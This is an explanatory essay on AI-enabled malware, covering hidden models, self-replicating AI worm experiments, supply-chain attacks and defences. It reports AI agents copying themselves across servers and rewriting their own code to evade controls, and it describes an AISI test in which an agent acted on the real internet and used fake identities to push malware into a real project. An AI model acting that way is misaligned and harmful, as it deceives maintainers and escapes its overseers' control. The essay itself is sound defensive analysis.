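Ordinary malware sends what it finds to a command server and receives instructions in return. The attacker, or a much larger model on his own computer, can make the decisions. An instruction may be only a few dozen bytes long, so the malware can be tiny, and the attacker can change his plans at any time. But defenders can notice the connection and block it.

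Malware with a hidden model doesn't need that connection while it makes decisions, and no AI company can interfere. Fleshman and Lucas add that the model can search the victim's files locally, so only a small result has to leave the network. Copying out 100 GB of documents for someone else to search would be much more conspicuous than sending one password.

But the attacker has to rely on a weak model and can't correct it when it goes wrong. Running the model also uses memory and processing power, which may reveal the malware. If defenders find the malware, they may also find its instructions in plain language, as ESET did with PromptLock. An attacker who wants to steal data also still needs a connection to send it out.

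So a command server is the better choice for most crimes. A typical home computer is always online, and nobody examines its traffic closely. A criminal who wants saved passwords also knows in advance what to look for and can write a short program to find it.

A hidden model makes more sense on a network with no internet connection, such as one in a power station or a military laboratory, or where defenders inspect all outgoing traffic. Even there, it isn't always necessary. Stuxnet, the worm that damaged Iranian centrifuges around 2010, could operate on isolated computers without AI because its makers had learned enough about the equipment to write fixed instructions. A model would help most if the attackers could get a program inside but didn't know what was there. Such an attack is more likely to interest an intelligence service than a criminal gang, and it requires the kind of planning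 that small models do badly.

In May 2026, John Hultquist, chief analyst at Google's threat intelligence group, said that malware like PROMPTSPY was already in use but "mostly experimental", because attackers had not yet found a version that worked on a large scale (Help Net Security, *Google researchers uncover criminal zero-day exploit likely built with AI*). PROMPTSPY consults Google's Gemini over the internet, so Hultquist was talking about malware that uses AI while it runs, not specifically malware that carries its own model.

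According to Help Net Security, a criminal group probably used a model to help write an exploit for a previously unknown flaw in a popular web administration tool. The exploit let someone with a stolen password get past the second login check, and the group planned to use it against many targets at once. Google worked with the tool's maker to disclose the flaw before that happened. Hackers linked to Russia also used AI to write harmless filler code that hid the real purpose of their malware.

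In these cases the attackers used the model before the attack, so it never had to be on the victim's machine. They could use the largest model available to them, test its output, and send the victim only a small finished program. It is hard to match that with a hidden model. Hultquist expects attackers to adopt malware that uses AI as it runs once they find something that works widely. Better models in browsers could make that easier, because attackers would no longer have to deliver the model themselves.

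## Models that copy themselves

In the attacks described so far, someone chooses the victims. A worm is malware that copies itself from machine to machine without human help, so no one has to choose them. If a worm carried a capable open-weight model, it could work out how to enter each new machine, and no AI company could cut off its access to the model. The person who released the worm might not be able to stop it either, in which case the machines' owners and their internet providers would have to.

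Such a worm has to find a machine, get into it, set up a working model there, and start again from the new machine. Finding a machine doesn't require AI. Mirai, a worm that took over cameras and routers in 2016, scanned the internet and tried default passwords. The other stages are harder. In 2025 Black, Cooper Stickland and colleagues introduced RepliBench, which separately tests skills such as obtaining computing power and copying a model's weights out of a company. The five leading models they tested had many of these skills but posed no credible threat of copying themselves.

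How easily the worm can spread also depends on what it copies. The Alignment Forum post *personality self replicators* distinguishes agents that copy their weights from agents that copy only their instructions and files. Instructions and files are small and easy to move, but the copy still needs a model to run on, and whoever runs that model can refuse to serve the copy.

Three studies from 2026 went further than RepliBench. Air, Reworr and colleagues, from the safety group Palisade Research, had agents break into web servers. Guan, Blanchard and colleagues, in *AI Agents Enable Adaptive Computer Worms*, released a worm into a simulated company network at the University of Toronto. William Zhou and Daniel Freeman of Anthropic worked with cheap home devices.

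| Experiment | Getting in | Setting up a working model | Repeating from the new machine |
|---|---|---|---|
| Palisade, web servers | Yes, through common types of flaw | Yes | Yes |
| Toronto worm, main runs | Yes, through known flaws | No, every copy used a shared pool of models | Yes, for up to seven generations |
| Toronto worm, separate test | No, the researchers supplied the passwords | Yes, in 22 of 32 attempts | Not tested |
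| Anthropic, hardware test | Not tested | Yes, on eight of nine kinds of machine | Not tested |
| Anthropic, network test | Hardly, since the devices had no password | Yes, but a different and much smaller model | Yes, under the direction of a model elsewhere |

Palisade's experiment is the only one in which the same model carried out every step. Qwen3.6-27B, an open-weight model with 27 billion parameters, broke into a server and set up a working copy of itself there in 33% of attempts. Claude Opus 4.6 succeeded in 81%, but it installed Qwen's weights because an agent that runs on a closed model can't access its own. A successful copy could then attack another machine. In one run, copies passed through servers in Canada, the United States, Finland and India in under three hours before the researchers stopped them, according to *AI Agents Can Self-Replicate Across Networks. Here's What the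 Data Actually Shows* (2026).

A success rate of 33% could let a worm keep spreading. If every copy tries four machines, it makes 1.3 new copies on average, and the total grows as long as that average stays above one. But the rate would probably be lower on real machines. Jamieson O'Reilly, a specialist in offensive security, compared many of the test environments to "soft jelly", according to Futurism's *Be Fruitful and Multiply*, and expected much less success in a company with even moderate monitoring. Experts interviewed for Live Science's *AI self-replication hacks 'no longer purely theoretical,' study finds* thought that sending hundreds of gigabytes of weights across a company's network would attract attention. A compressed model of Qwen's size is only about 15 GB, so that objection applies more to larger models. The more serious obstacle is that Qwen ran on an A100, a data-centre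 chip that few homes or offices have.

### The Toronto worm

Guan and colleagues built a network of 33 virtual machines that imitated a company's servers, workstations and smart devices, and gave every machine at least one security flaw. They released the worm from a single machine and left it alone for seven days, and did this 15 times. On average the worm gained administrator access to 23.1 machines and copied itself to 20.4 of them, or 62% of the network. (The paper says that it broke into 73.8% of the network, but 23.1 out of 33 is 70%.)

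Ordinary worms carry a fixed list of flaws to exploit. WannaCry, which disrupted British hospitals in 2017, relied on a flaw that Microsoft had fixed months earlier, so installing the patch was enough to block it. The Toronto worm instead used a model to examine each machine, identify likely weaknesses, and write an attack for them, so patching one flaw would have closed only one of its routes. It did not have to discover unknown flaws. Three of the machines had flaws published after the model's training ended, and the worm used public descriptions to take control of them in 41 of 67 attempts.

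Guan and colleagues used an unmodified open-weight model from 2025 that fits on a single chip with 80 GB of memory. Models of this size plan badly, so the researchers compensated with a surrounding program that kept notes, supplied guidance on the problem at hand, made the model drop approaches that kept failing, and handled the routine parts of copying. Even with this help, only 44% of attempts to break in succeeded, and about two thirds of the failures came from errors in the attack code. The attack still spread through most of the network because when one copy failed on a machine, another could try again later.

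In the main runs, the worm copied only its agent program, not its model. The researchers had only 30 suitable chips for 15 networks, so they kept the models in a shared pool outside the simulated company. Each new copy sent its requests back through the copies that had produced it to the first machine, which passed them on to the pool. Disconnecting that machine would have cut off every copy from its model. Guan and colleagues write that the worm has no single point whose removal would stop it, which is true of their design but not of these runs.

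They tested the missing stage separately. The agent received administrator passwords for the five machines that were supposed to have suitable chips, and it set up a working model in 22 of 32 attempts. When it didn't have to install a model, it launched a copy of itself in 30 of 32 attempts. The Toronto agent could spread by its own decisions and could usually install a model, but nobody has shown it doing both in one run. It would also need to find enough suitable machines. Guan and colleagues estimate that between 15 and 20 million data-centre chips were shipped in four years, most of them with enough memory. Many of those chips are in data centres with professional security staff, and an ordinary office may have no such chips.

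The simulated company was an easy target in other ways, with no antivirus software and every machine able to reach every other. The researchers also gave the worm no way to hide, partly to avoid helping criminals. *Compositional Threat Analysis of Latent Compromise in LLM Agent Systems* (2026) therefore treats the experiment as better evidence of adaptation than of covert operation, and notes that dividing up a network, cancelling stolen passwords and installing patches would still block the worm's routes. Defenders would have some time to do this, since the worm needed hundreds of requests to the model for each target and took about five days to reach half the network.

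The experiment is also one of the more reassuring examples of confinement. Several times, the agent rewrote its own code after a failed attempt, sometimes to get around security controls on the machine it was attacking. Nothing escaped, because the researchers had put every barrier outside the virtual machines, where the agent could not control them even with administrator access inside. An agent that can edit its own code can also produce false logs, so the researchers checked directly which machines it had taken over.

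### Fifteen television boxes

Zhou and Freeman tested whether a self-copying model could run on cheap household devices instead of data-centre chips, in a study Anthropic published on 12 October 2026. They bought 15 unbranded Android TV boxes for about $55 each. No single box could hold Gemma 4 26B, an open-weight model from Google with 26 billion parameters, so they put two of its layers on each box, according to La Nouvelle Tribune's *Anthropic alerte sur des IA capables de se copier seules* (2026). Together the boxes produced 0.39 tokens a second. At that speed, the 23,000 tokens that New York University's ransomware prototype used for one attack would take more than 16 hours.

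People had set up those boxes. To test whether a small model could do this work itself, Zhou and Freeman gave Qwen3.5-9B, which has nine billion parameters, access to nine kinds of machine, from hobbyists' circuit boards to Macs and data-centre chips. It got a model running on eight of them. In a further test, each generation of copies left notes for the next about what had and hadn't worked. Centrum.cz's *Umělá inteligence jako domácí virus* reports that the success rate rose from 45% in the first generation to between 61% and 84% in later ones. These figures cover only the set-up stage, so they don't measure how often a copy completes the whole chain.

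Zhou and Freeman tested the whole chain on eight simulated Android devices in Google's cloud. Each had a maintenance connection that anyone on the network could use without a password. They deliberately made the break-in trivial and call the result an upper bound on real-world success. GLM-5.2, an open-weight model, reached all eight devices in four of five runs and seven in the other. No other open-weight model completed the chain without GLM-5.2's help.

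Tom's Hardware's *Anthropic warns of self-replicating AI worm threat that doesn't need data centers* points out that GLM-5.2 did not copy itself. It has 744 billion parameters, takes up more than a terabyte, and ran on a separate server throughout. It installed Llama 3.1 8B, a model about a hundredth of its size, on each device. The models that can complete the chain are therefore far too large to fit on the devices.

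A worm that overcame this problem would still have little computing power. Zhou and Freeman used Kimwolf as an example, a botnet (a network of hijacked devices under criminal control) that infected more than two million devices, mostly TV boxes. If each copy of the model were spread across 15 boxes, a botnet that size would hold about 133,000 copies, but their combined computing power would be no more than that of 40 Nvidia H100 chips, which is fewer than many companies own. Anthropic is more concerned about how anyone would shut the worm down than about its computing power.

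### Spread against clean-up

Defenders usually stop a botnet by closing its command servers. Google did this to a network of more than 1.3 million Android TV boxes whose manufacturer had installed malware on them, according to ChannelNews' *Google-Certified Android TV Boxes Hit By Malware As AI Worm Threat Emerges*. The malware is still on the boxes and can reinstall itself, but the servers that controlled it are gone. A worm with its own model would not need command servers, so defenders would have to clean infected devices faster than the worm infected new ones.

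Suppose that the number of infected devices would double every T days if nobody interfered, and that clean-up removes a constant share of them each day. After t days the number is

N(t) = N(0) × e^((g − r)t)

where g, the growth rate, is ln 2 / T, and r is the removal rate. The worm shrinks whenever r is greater than g.

When internet providers quarantined customers with Mirai-infected devices, 92% of the infections were gone within 14 days, La Nouvelle Tribune reports. The remaining 8% gives an estimate for the clean-up rate r of −ln(0.08)/14, or 0.180 a day. A worm that doubles every five days without clean-up has a growth rate of 0.139 a day, which is below r, so it would shrink. One that doubles every three days has a rate of 0.231 and would keep spreading. The two rates are equal at a doubling time of 3.8 days.

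Among customers who received no notice, 74% of infections disappeared in the same period, which gives a removal rate of only 0.096 a day. The table shows what would happen to worms that spread at different speeds.

| Doubling time without clean-up | Growth rate per day | With quarantine | With no notice to customers |
|---|---|---|---|
| 3 days | 0.231 | Doubles every 14 days | Doubles every 5 days |
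| 5 days | 0.139 | Halves every 17 days | Doubles every 16 days |
| 8 days | 0.087 | Halves every 7 days | Halves every 72 days |

For the worm that doubles every five days, quarantine makes the difference between slow decline and slow growth.

These doubling times are assumptions, but the Anthropic study gives some idea of what is realistic. Centrum.cz reports that setting up a smaller model took 28 to 51 hours, and a larger one 71 to 150 hours. If a copy never failed and spent no time on anything else, the number of copies would double every one to two days with the smaller model and every three to six days with the larger. If the smaller model could complete the chain, it would spread too fast for even quarantine to contain. Quarantine might or might not contain the larger one.

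The calculation leaves out several things that would help the worm. Not every provider quarantines its customers. If half of the infected devices belonged to customers of providers that did, the average removal rate would be about 0.138, and the five-day worm would stay about the same size. Providers also have to notice the infection before they can act, and a five-day worm grows 64-fold in a month. A cleaned device can be infected again, because many cheap devices never get patched. The security expert Bruce Schneier told Scripps News, in *AI could soon spread through cheap smart devices, Anthropic warns*, that the way to patch a home router is to throw it away and buy a new one. Mirai existed only in a device's working memory, so restarting the device removed it, which probably explains many of the infections that disappeared without notice. A worm that stored its weights permanently would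 survive a restart.

Other omissions help the defenders. Growth slows down as vulnerable devices run out, and the Toronto worm's growth was roughly linear even at the start, when the formula assumes that it is exponential. A model split across 15 boxes is also fragile, because it stops working if any one of them goes missing. If quarantine removes boxes independently at 0.180 a day, the average time until the first of the 15 disappears is

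1 / (15 × 0.180) = 0.37 days

or about nine hours, far less than it takes to set up another copy. The worm could keep spare boxes for every part of the model, but each copy would then need more boxes and the worm would spread more slowly. This makes a worm of the kind that Zhou and Freeman demonstrated look easier to suppress than the simple comparison of growth and removal suggests, at least where providers act.

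### How soon, and how serious

Anthropic estimates that small models will reach GLM-5.2's level by the end of 2026 if they keep improving at their historical rate. The Straits Times' *AI models may soon self-replicate without access to data centres* adds that the company expects small models that copy their own weights to appear soon afterwards. Dario Amodei, Anthropic's chief executive, warned in September that within a year or less AI might be able to hijack "the entire internet" with a persistent botnet. *Anthropic предупреждает* (2026), an article on the Russian technology site iXBT, gives his estimate as 6 to 12 months, which is between April and October 2027 if counted from the study's publication.

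Reaching GLM-5.2's level would only mean passing the same test, in which every device was open to anyone. A real worm would also have to break into devices, while running as slowly as a model does on TV boxes. Zhou and Freeman are unsure what form self-copying AI will take. According to Cybernews' *Self-replicating AI models could soon usurp your fridge, Anthropic warns*, they mention a slow worm on household devices, a model skilled enough to break into data centres quickly, and one that cheats people out of computing credits. Their experiments didn't test the last two.

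Outside researchers disagree with Anthropic more about the consequences of self-copying models than about when they will appear. Chris Canal, whose company EquiStamp evaluates models for AI developers and governments, said in Engadget's *What happens when AI starts self-replicating?* that he would have expected to be really worried around the summer of 2027, which is within Amodei's range. Michael Bailey of Georgia Tech, who co-wrote a 2017 study of Mirai, also expects self-copying models to appear. But he noted that Mirai already ran on many kinds of device, with people adapting it to each one. A model could do that work instead, which would change the economics of attack and defence without producing new kinds of attack. He didn't think Anthropic had demonstrated even this "in a compelling way".

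In the Otago Daily Times' *Anthropic warns AI models may soon self-replicate*, Ciaran Martin, a former head of Britain's National Cyber Security Centre, called the study an interesting technical paper with more than a hint of "vendor exaggeration". Anthropic sells access to closed models, so a warning about open ones suits its business. But the experiments seem sound for what they tested, and Zhou and Freeman disclosed how easy they had made the break-in. Jessica Ji of Georgetown University thought it reasonable to consider the possibility after the summer's incidents, but said nobody yet knows how likely it is.

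Evidence from November supports one part of the forecast. Google's threat researchers reported that criminals had, for the first time, used AI to find and exploit flaws without human involvement (Help Net Security's *Google finds AI agent writing and launching exploits* (2026)). They found a system of agents on a server that its operator had left exposed. The system turned newly released patches into working attacks, and the victims appeared to be mainly French websites. Real attackers have automated the break-in stage, at least against popular web applications. But this system ran on the operator's own server, and Google did not describe it as copying itself. TecnoAndroid's *Worm AI, i test mostrano malware che si adattano come un polpo* likewise describes AI worms as experiments that nobody has observed in the field.

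For now, criminals can get a capable model more easily by stealing someone else's access to one. Help Net Security describes a botnet that used leaked credentials to send millions of requests to AI models in about 24 hours, and other cases in which thieves ran up more than $100,000 in charges in a day. A stolen account gives criminals a far stronger model than 15 TV boxes can run, but only until someone cancels the credentials.

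## Keeping hidden code out of software

Most programs contain code that their makers didn't write. *Wolves in the Repository* (Przymus and Durieux, 2025) cites an estimate that 90% of modern applications include open-source components, which anyone can read, copy and reuse. The maker of a video player might write the menus but take the code that unpacks compressed files from a volunteer's project. Programmers work on source code, which people can read. A program called a compiler then translates it into machine code, usually on a separate computer called a build server, and users receive the result as a download or an automatic update.

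An attacker who adds something at any of these stages can reach everyone who trusts the maker. This is called a supply-chain attack. In the three cases below, the attackers delivered ordinary malware, but an attacker could deliver a hidden AI model the same way.

### A patient volunteer

XZ Utils is a set of tools for compressing files. *Human-Certified Module Repositories for the AI Age* (2026) notes that nearly 30,000 packages in Debian and Ubuntu, two popular versions of Linux, used it. One volunteer, Lasse Collin, had maintained it since 2009.

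In October 2021 someone using the name Jia Tan, presumably a pseudonym, began sending Collin small improvements. *On the critical path to implant backdoors* (2024) describes how another user, "Jigar Kumar", then complained about slow releases and put pressure on Collin. Przymus and Durieux think the attacker probably created several such accounts. Jia Tan could change the project's code directly by the end of 2022 and took over most of the routine maintenance in 2023. *Towards Socio-Technical Topology-Aware Adaptive Threat Detection in Software Supply Chains* (2025) counts more than 500 contributions by Jia Tan to various projects, and nearly all of this work seems to have been useful.

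On 23 February 2024 the project released a version with a backdoor, according to *Beneath the Mask* (2025). Here "backdoor" means a hidden way into a machine, not a behaviour trained into a model's weights. It targeted the program that administrators use to log in to servers remotely. On some Linux systems this program loads part of XZ indirectly, so the malicious code could interfere with the check on who was logging in. Anyone with the attacker's secret key could get in without the right password.

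Most of the malicious code was disguised as damaged test files, which a compression project has good reason to keep. The instruction that activated it was in the release package but not in the public repository, where other programmers would normally read the code. Release packages often differ slightly from the repository, so the difference alone was not suspicious.

Andres Freund, a software developer at Microsoft, noticed that logins on his test machine were using too much processing time. With the new version of XZ, a failed login took about 0.8 seconds instead of 0.3. The delay led him to discover the attack, which Jia Tan had spent two years and five months on. Freund (2024) warned other developers in *backdoor in upstream xz/liblzma leading to ssh server compromise* on 29 March, five weeks after the release. Few Linux versions other than test editions had adopted the new XZ by then.

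### A compromised build server

SolarWinds, an American company, sells a program called Orion that large organisations use to monitor their networks. By early 2020 intruders had placed malware on the server that built Orion. When the server began compiling the program, the malware replaced one source file with a version that contained a backdoor, then restored the original afterwards. SolarWinds' programmers could therefore have reviewed their source code without finding the backdoor.

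From March 2020 the company sent out the result as a normal update, and up to 18,000 customers installed it. The backdoor stayed inactive for up to two weeks before contacting its operators, who then chose which victims to pursue. They broke further into the networks of about 100 companies and nine US federal agencies. Nobody outside noticed until December, when the security company FireEye investigated a theft from its own network. The US government later attributed the operation to Russia's foreign intelligence service.

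### A disguise that works

Attackers can make a product that people trust instead of corrupting an existing one. Trend Micro's *EvilAI Operators Use AI-Generated Code and Fake Apps for Far-Reaching Attacks* describes a 2025 campaign in which criminals distributed programs including a recipe manager, a PDF editor and a tool for finding instruction manuals. The programs did these jobs, but in the background they also copied data from the user's browser and stayed in constant contact with a server that sent them commands.

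The criminals advertised the programs online and offered them on new websites that looked like those of real software companies. Many of the files had valid digital signatures in the names of small companies that had registered in 2024 or 2025. Trend Micro suggests the criminals may have founded disposable companies to get new signing certificates whenever old ones were revoked, but it didn't establish who was behind them.

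On 29 August, Trend Micro began counting cases of malware it named EvilAI, and within a week it had found them in Europe, Asia and the Americas. Its counts are unreliable, since it lists 56 cases for Europe but 58 for France alone. It chose the name because the programs posed as AI tools and the attackers apparently used AI to write code that looked clean to antivirus software. The malware still took its orders from an ordinary command server.

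This would also be the easiest way to deliver a hidden model. Several hundred megabytes of weights would look out of place in a compression tool, but a recipe manager could advertise an AI cooking assistant, install the model openly, and also use it to search the user's documents.

### Thompson's compiler

Reading a program's source code can't prove that the program is free of hidden code. Ken Thompson, one of the creators of Unix, explained why in his 1984 lecture *Reflections on Trusting Trust*. His argument relies on the fact that a compiler is itself a program, and that programmers normally use the old version to compile the new one.

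1. An attacker alters a compiler's source code so that whenever the compiler translates the login program, it adds a secret password that always works. The source code of the login program is still clean, but anyone who reads the compiler's source code can see the alteration.
2. The attacker adds another alteration, so that whenever the compiler translates the source code of a compiler, it inserts both alterations into the result.
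3. He compiles this source code once and installs the resulting compiler.
4. He deletes both alterations from the source code.
5. When someone compiles the clean source code with the installed compiler, the result is another corrupt compiler, which again adds the password to the login program.

After step 4, all of the source code is harmless. Recompiling everything doesn't help, because the corruption passes from one compiler to the next. Real attackers have used part of this idea. *Shape-Shifting Malicious Code in Software Backdoors via Language Models* (Ebrahimi Fard, Weissberg and colleagues, 2026) mentions XcodeGhost, an altered copy of Apple's programming tools that put malicious code into iPhone apps without their developers' knowledge.

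The computer scientist David A. Wheeler published a way to detect Thompson's attack in 2005. Let A be the suspect compiler, s its source code, and T a compiler that someone else made independently. If C(X, s) is the machine code that compiler X produces from s, Wheeler's test computes

X₁ = C(T, s)

X₂ = C(X₁, s)

and compares X₂ with A. The machine code of X₁ will differ from that of A, because two compilers rarely translate a program in exactly the same way. But if A is honest, X₁ and A behave identically, since both are translations of the same source code. They should therefore give identical results when they compile s. X₁ produces X₂, and A produces a copy of itself. If X₂ and A match in every bit, the suspect compiler does what its source code says. If A contains Thompson's alterations, X₂ will lack them and the two will differ.

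T can have faults, or even a backdoor, provided it doesn't tamper with s in the same way as A. An attacker would have to corrupt both compilers to pass the test. The test also requires compilers that always give the same output for the same input, or an uncorrupted compiler could fail. Passing shows only that the machine code matches the source code, so someone still has to read the source code and recognise anything malicious in it. Weights have no readable source code, so a reader could not learn what a model will do even from a perfect match between the model and its training data.

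### Five safeguards

Companies and volunteers already check software in several ways before it reaches users. The table shows whether each check would have stopped the three attacks and what it can reveal about a file of weights.

| Safeguard | XZ Utils | SolarWinds | EvilAI | A file of weights |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Code signing | No | No | No | Who published it, and whether anyone has changed it since |
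| Store review | Doesn't apply | Doesn't apply | Possibly | That it is there, and how it behaved in a short test |
| List of components | No, but it helps with the clean-up | No | No | Its name and version, if the publisher is honest |
| Reproducible builds | Only if the builder starts from the repository | Yes, with a build on a separate server | No | Very little, because training is hard to repeat exactly |
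| Review by a second person | Possibly | No | No | Where it came from, but not what it will do |

**Code signing** proves that a file came from whoever holds a certain key and that nobody has altered it since. The publisher reduces the file to a fingerprint, which is a number h, and in one common method uses a secret number d to calculate

signature = hᵈ mod n

where "mod n" means the remainder after dividing by n. The number n is public, and so is another number, e. The user's computer checks that

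signatureᵉ mod n = h

With the toy values n = 33, d = 7 and e = 3, a fingerprint of 4 gives a signature of 16. The check works because 16³ is 4,096, which leaves a remainder of 4 when divided by 33. In practice n has more than 600 digits, and nobody knows a feasible way to work out d from the public numbers.

None of the three attackers had to forge a signature. Jia Tan was entitled to sign XZ releases, SolarWinds signed the altered update itself, and EvilAI's operators had certificates. Signing does protect files, including model weights, from being altered after the publisher has signed them. But a model with a valid signature can still contain a backdoor. *Human-Certified Module Repositories for the AI Age* recommends public logs of every signature, which would make it harder to secretly sign a special version for a few victims.

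In **store review**, a company such as Apple or Google examines an app before offering it. Approval shows that the reviewers found nothing forbidden in the version they saw, in the time they had. XZ and Orion didn't reach users through app stores, and EvilAI's operators avoided stores by using their own websites. A reviewer might have asked why a recipe manager was reading browser data, but the program could have behaved well until the review was over. Apple's reviewers approved apps containing XcodeGhost in 2015.

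Reviewers can easily see that an app includes a large model, and they can test it with some prompts. They could also require the developer to declare what the model is for, and check which files the app can open. These steps would limit the harm a hidden model could do, even though reviewers can't read its weights.

**A list of components**, often called a software bill of materials, records the parts that a product's maker believes it contains, or wants others to believe it contains. The infected XZ would have appeared on such a list as an ordinary compression tool with a recent version number. But once Freund published his warning, companies with accurate lists could find affected machines much faster. SolarWinds' backdoor was inside the company's own code, so the list would not have changed, and EvilAI's operators could have listed whatever they liked. A list can also include a model with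 its fingerprint, which would help owners tell a declared model from an undeclared one.

**Reproducible builds** let several people compile the same source code separately and get exactly the same file. If their files are identical, they match the source code, unless every build was corrupted in the same way. This check would have exposed the SolarWinds attack if someone had compiled Orion's clean source code on another server and compared the result with the update. Since the source code wasn't public, only SolarWinds or an auditor with access could have done this.

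Someone who rebuilt XZ from the release package would have reproduced the backdoor, because the package contained the instruction that activated it, while someone who started from the public repository would have got a clean program and noticed the mismatch. *Beneath the Mask* describes backseat-signed, a tool created after the attack that helps verify the connection between a Linux package and the original source code.

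Developers can rarely reproduce a model's weights in this way. Training runs on many chips at once, and the order in which they add numbers can vary, which changes how the results are rounded. A computer that kept only three digits would calculate (10,000 − 10,000) + 1 as 1, but 10,000 + (−10,000 + 1) as 0, because it would round −9,999 to −10,000. The differences in real training are far smaller, but they build up over billions of steps. Even a developer who eliminated them would need to spend as much on the repeat as on the original training, and the repeat would reproduce any backdoor that came from poisoned text.

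**Review by a second person** shows that someone other than the author looked at a change and accepted it. SolarWinds' reviewers would have seen clean code, and EvilAI's operators had no reason to ask for a review. Review might have helped with XZ. Freund found that the project's tests didn't use the damaged files in the first infected version, and a second maintainer might have asked what those files were for. But a reviewer who looked only at the repository would not have seen the instruction that activated them.

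People are also poor at spotting well-hidden code. Ebrahimi Fard and colleagues used a language model to disguise malicious code as ordinary documentation and scripts, then showed the results to 28 people, who on average did little better than chance. The researchers conclude that projects should pay more attention to who contributes, but acknowledge that volunteers have little time to vet strangers.

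Extra reviewers, like extra layers of defence around a sandbox, help only if they are independent. If five independent reviewers each have a 30% chance of noticing a problem, there is an 83% chance that at least one will. Reviewers who secretly work for the attacker contribute nothing, and an AI agent can now create such reviewers using fake identities.

### False identities in an AI test

Between 25 and 28 July 2026, the UK AI Security Institute (AISI) was testing the hacking skills of seven models on simulated networks. According to AISI's *Incident Report* (2026), agents took 19 unauthorised actions on the real internet, in 10 of 122 runs. Anthropic's Mythos 5 took 17 of them and OpenAI's GPT-5.6 Sol took two. AISI had switched off the developers' filters against hacking and given the agents internet access, so they didn't have to escape from a sandbox.

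*UK Cyber Test*, Gooding's article for the security company Socket, draws on AISI's technical report to describe the most serious run, which lasted 34.5 hours. The agent searched the web for names from the simulated network and, by coincidence, found a real open-source project on GitHub, a site where programmers publish and discuss code. It wrongly concluded that the simulated network would install the project's next version, so it offered the project a genuine bug fix with malware hidden inside.

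Another GitHub user became suspicious, ran the code in an isolated environment and warned the maintainer. The agent then used a second account to pose as an independent reviewer who had found the code safe, and timed the comments from its two accounts to seem unrelated. It also sent files and messages under invented names to persuade the maintainer to accept the change. When this convinced no one, it edited its earlier posts and presented the malware as an accident, but the maintainer refused the code.

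The agent's methods were similar to Jia Tan's, but it tried to gain trust in a day and a half, while Jia Tan took years. Its haste probably made it easier to catch. One person can't spend two years on each of a thousand projects, but an operator could have many agents make useful contributions until they were trusted. Nobody has shown that an agent can keep this up for years.

AISI found no resulting harm, but said the margin was sometimes narrow and depended on "human vigilance rather than a technical barrier". The agents got further where no person had to approve anything. Gooding reports that at least 53 of GitHub's automated update checkers executed code planted in another run, though it didn't break out of their sandboxes. The malicious package from Anthropic's tests had also reached real systems without anyone reviewing it.

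The test conditions make it hard to say how often this would happen elsewhere. In the two most serious runs, faulty instructions had ruled out the intended way into the simulated network. The technical report, which Willison quotes, also leaves it unclear how far the model recognised that it was dealing with real people, though the effect on the maintainer was the same either way.

*AI agent used fake identities to push malicious code* (Mitchell, 2026) reports that, after the incident, security specialists warned against approval that rests on one person's judgement. The project would need to verify a second approver's identity by some means other than a GitHub account. Identity checks would be a real loss for open source, where many people contribute anonymously for good reasons, so it may be best to require them only of people who can approve changes or publish releases.

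### Legal duties for software makers

The European Union's Cyber Resilience Act makes manufacturers legally responsible for the security of their digital products. It covers software and devices, and takes effect in stages.

| Date | What begins |
|---|---|
| 10 December 2024 | The Act enters into force |
| 11 June 2026 | Rules for the organisations that will assess products |
| 11 September 2026 | Duty to report exploited flaws and severe incidents |
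| 11 December 2027 | The remaining duties, including security requirements for new products |

According to the European Commission's *Cyber Resilience Act* page, a maker must send a warning within 24 hours of learning that attackers are exploiting a flaw in its product, or of a severe incident that affects the product's security, and a full notification within 72 hours. A final report is due 14 days after a remedy for the flaw becomes available, or within a month for a severe incident. TechTarget notes that severe incidents include the introduction of malicious code into a product, so a company hit by an attack like the one on SolarWinds would have to report it. The duty wouldn't have shortened the nine months in which SolarWinds was unaware of the attack, because it applies only once the maker learns of the problem.

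From December 2027 makers must also keep a list of their products' components, according to *Cyber Resilience Act*, a guide by the consultancy noze. The Act, published on EUR-Lex, the EU's law database, sets fines for breaking the main requirements at up to €15 million or 2.5% of worldwide annual turnover, whichever is higher. A company with a turnover of €2 billion could therefore be fined up to €50 million. Authorities can order products off the market, and inspectors may buy them under a false identity to test them. Products sold before December 2027 are exempt from the new security requirements unless the maker substantially changes them, but the reporting duty already applies to them.

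Companies may not be ready in time. Lupa.cz's *CRA se blíží. Připraveni na něj nejsme* (2026), a sponsored article, reports that many of the technical standards were still drafts in the autumn of 2026. It raises the possibility that the EU will have to postpone the deadline, as it did for parts of its AI Act.

The Act is aimed at careless makers, so it fits SolarWinds much better than the other two cases. It generally exempts volunteers like Collin who earn nothing from their software. Organisations that support open-source projects have some duties but can't be fined. But a company that builds XZ into a commercial product must check it with due care. EvilAI's operators would have little to fear from a fine on one of their companies, because they could quickly abandon it.

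### Deterring intruders

For people like EvilAI's operators, criminal law matters more. Britain's Computer Misuse Act and the American Computer Fraud and Abuse Act make it a crime to break into computers, and most other countries have similar laws. A user who installs a recipe manager hasn't given its makers permission to take her passwords, so her click on "install" is no defence.

In a simple economic model, the threat of punishment deters a criminal if

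p × L > G

where p is his chance of being caught and convicted, L is what the punishment would cost him, and G is what he expects to gain. If he would gain $100,000 and values his freedom and reputation at $1 million, p has to be above 10%. Longer sentences increase L, but they achieve little if p is close to zero.

Police can raise p for criminals who live where they can arrest them. The three young men who created Mirai lived in the United States, and they pleaded guilty in 2017, about a year after their worm's largest attacks. A foreign intelligence officer is much safer, because his government won't hand him over for following its orders. In 2018 the United States charged 12 Russian military intelligence officers with hacking, including members of the unit behind APT28. In 2025 Ukraine's response team linked APT28 to LAMEHUG. After the SolarWinds attack, the United States imposed sanctions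 on Russia and expelled ten diplomats. Such penalties do a state some harm, but it may accept them in exchange for access to nine federal agencies.

Some governments tolerate gangs that attack only foreigners, so criminals and states aren't always clearly separate. AI agents don't fit the model at all, because they can't be imprisoned and computer crime laws usually require intent, which AISI's staff didn't have when their agent deceived the maintainer. Any legal pressure has to fall on the people who run the agents, for instance through a duty to monitor them.

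AI may also change who needs deterring. In September Anthropic (2026) reported that lone hackers using its models had sustained attacks on many victims at once, which used to require the staff and tools of a state. More of the people capable of a serious attack are therefore people the police could arrest. But investigators can no longer assume that a sophisticated attack comes from a government, which may make the attacker harder to identify.

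## Detecting a hidden model on a machine

The safeguards described so far work before a program reaches its users. If a program with a hidden model gets past them, someone has to find it on the machine by examining files or watching how the program behaves. No method can do this perfectly, and computer scientists have known why since the 1980s.

### The contradictory virus

Fred Cohen, a computer scientist, proved in *Cure of Computer Viruses* (1984) that no program can correctly pick out every virus. He defined a virus as a program that infects other programs by inserting a copy of itself, which may be slightly altered. His proof works by contradiction, much like Turing's proof about programs that run forever:

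1. Suppose a program called D can read any program and always correctly output whether it is a virus.
2. Write a program V that begins by running D on V's own text.
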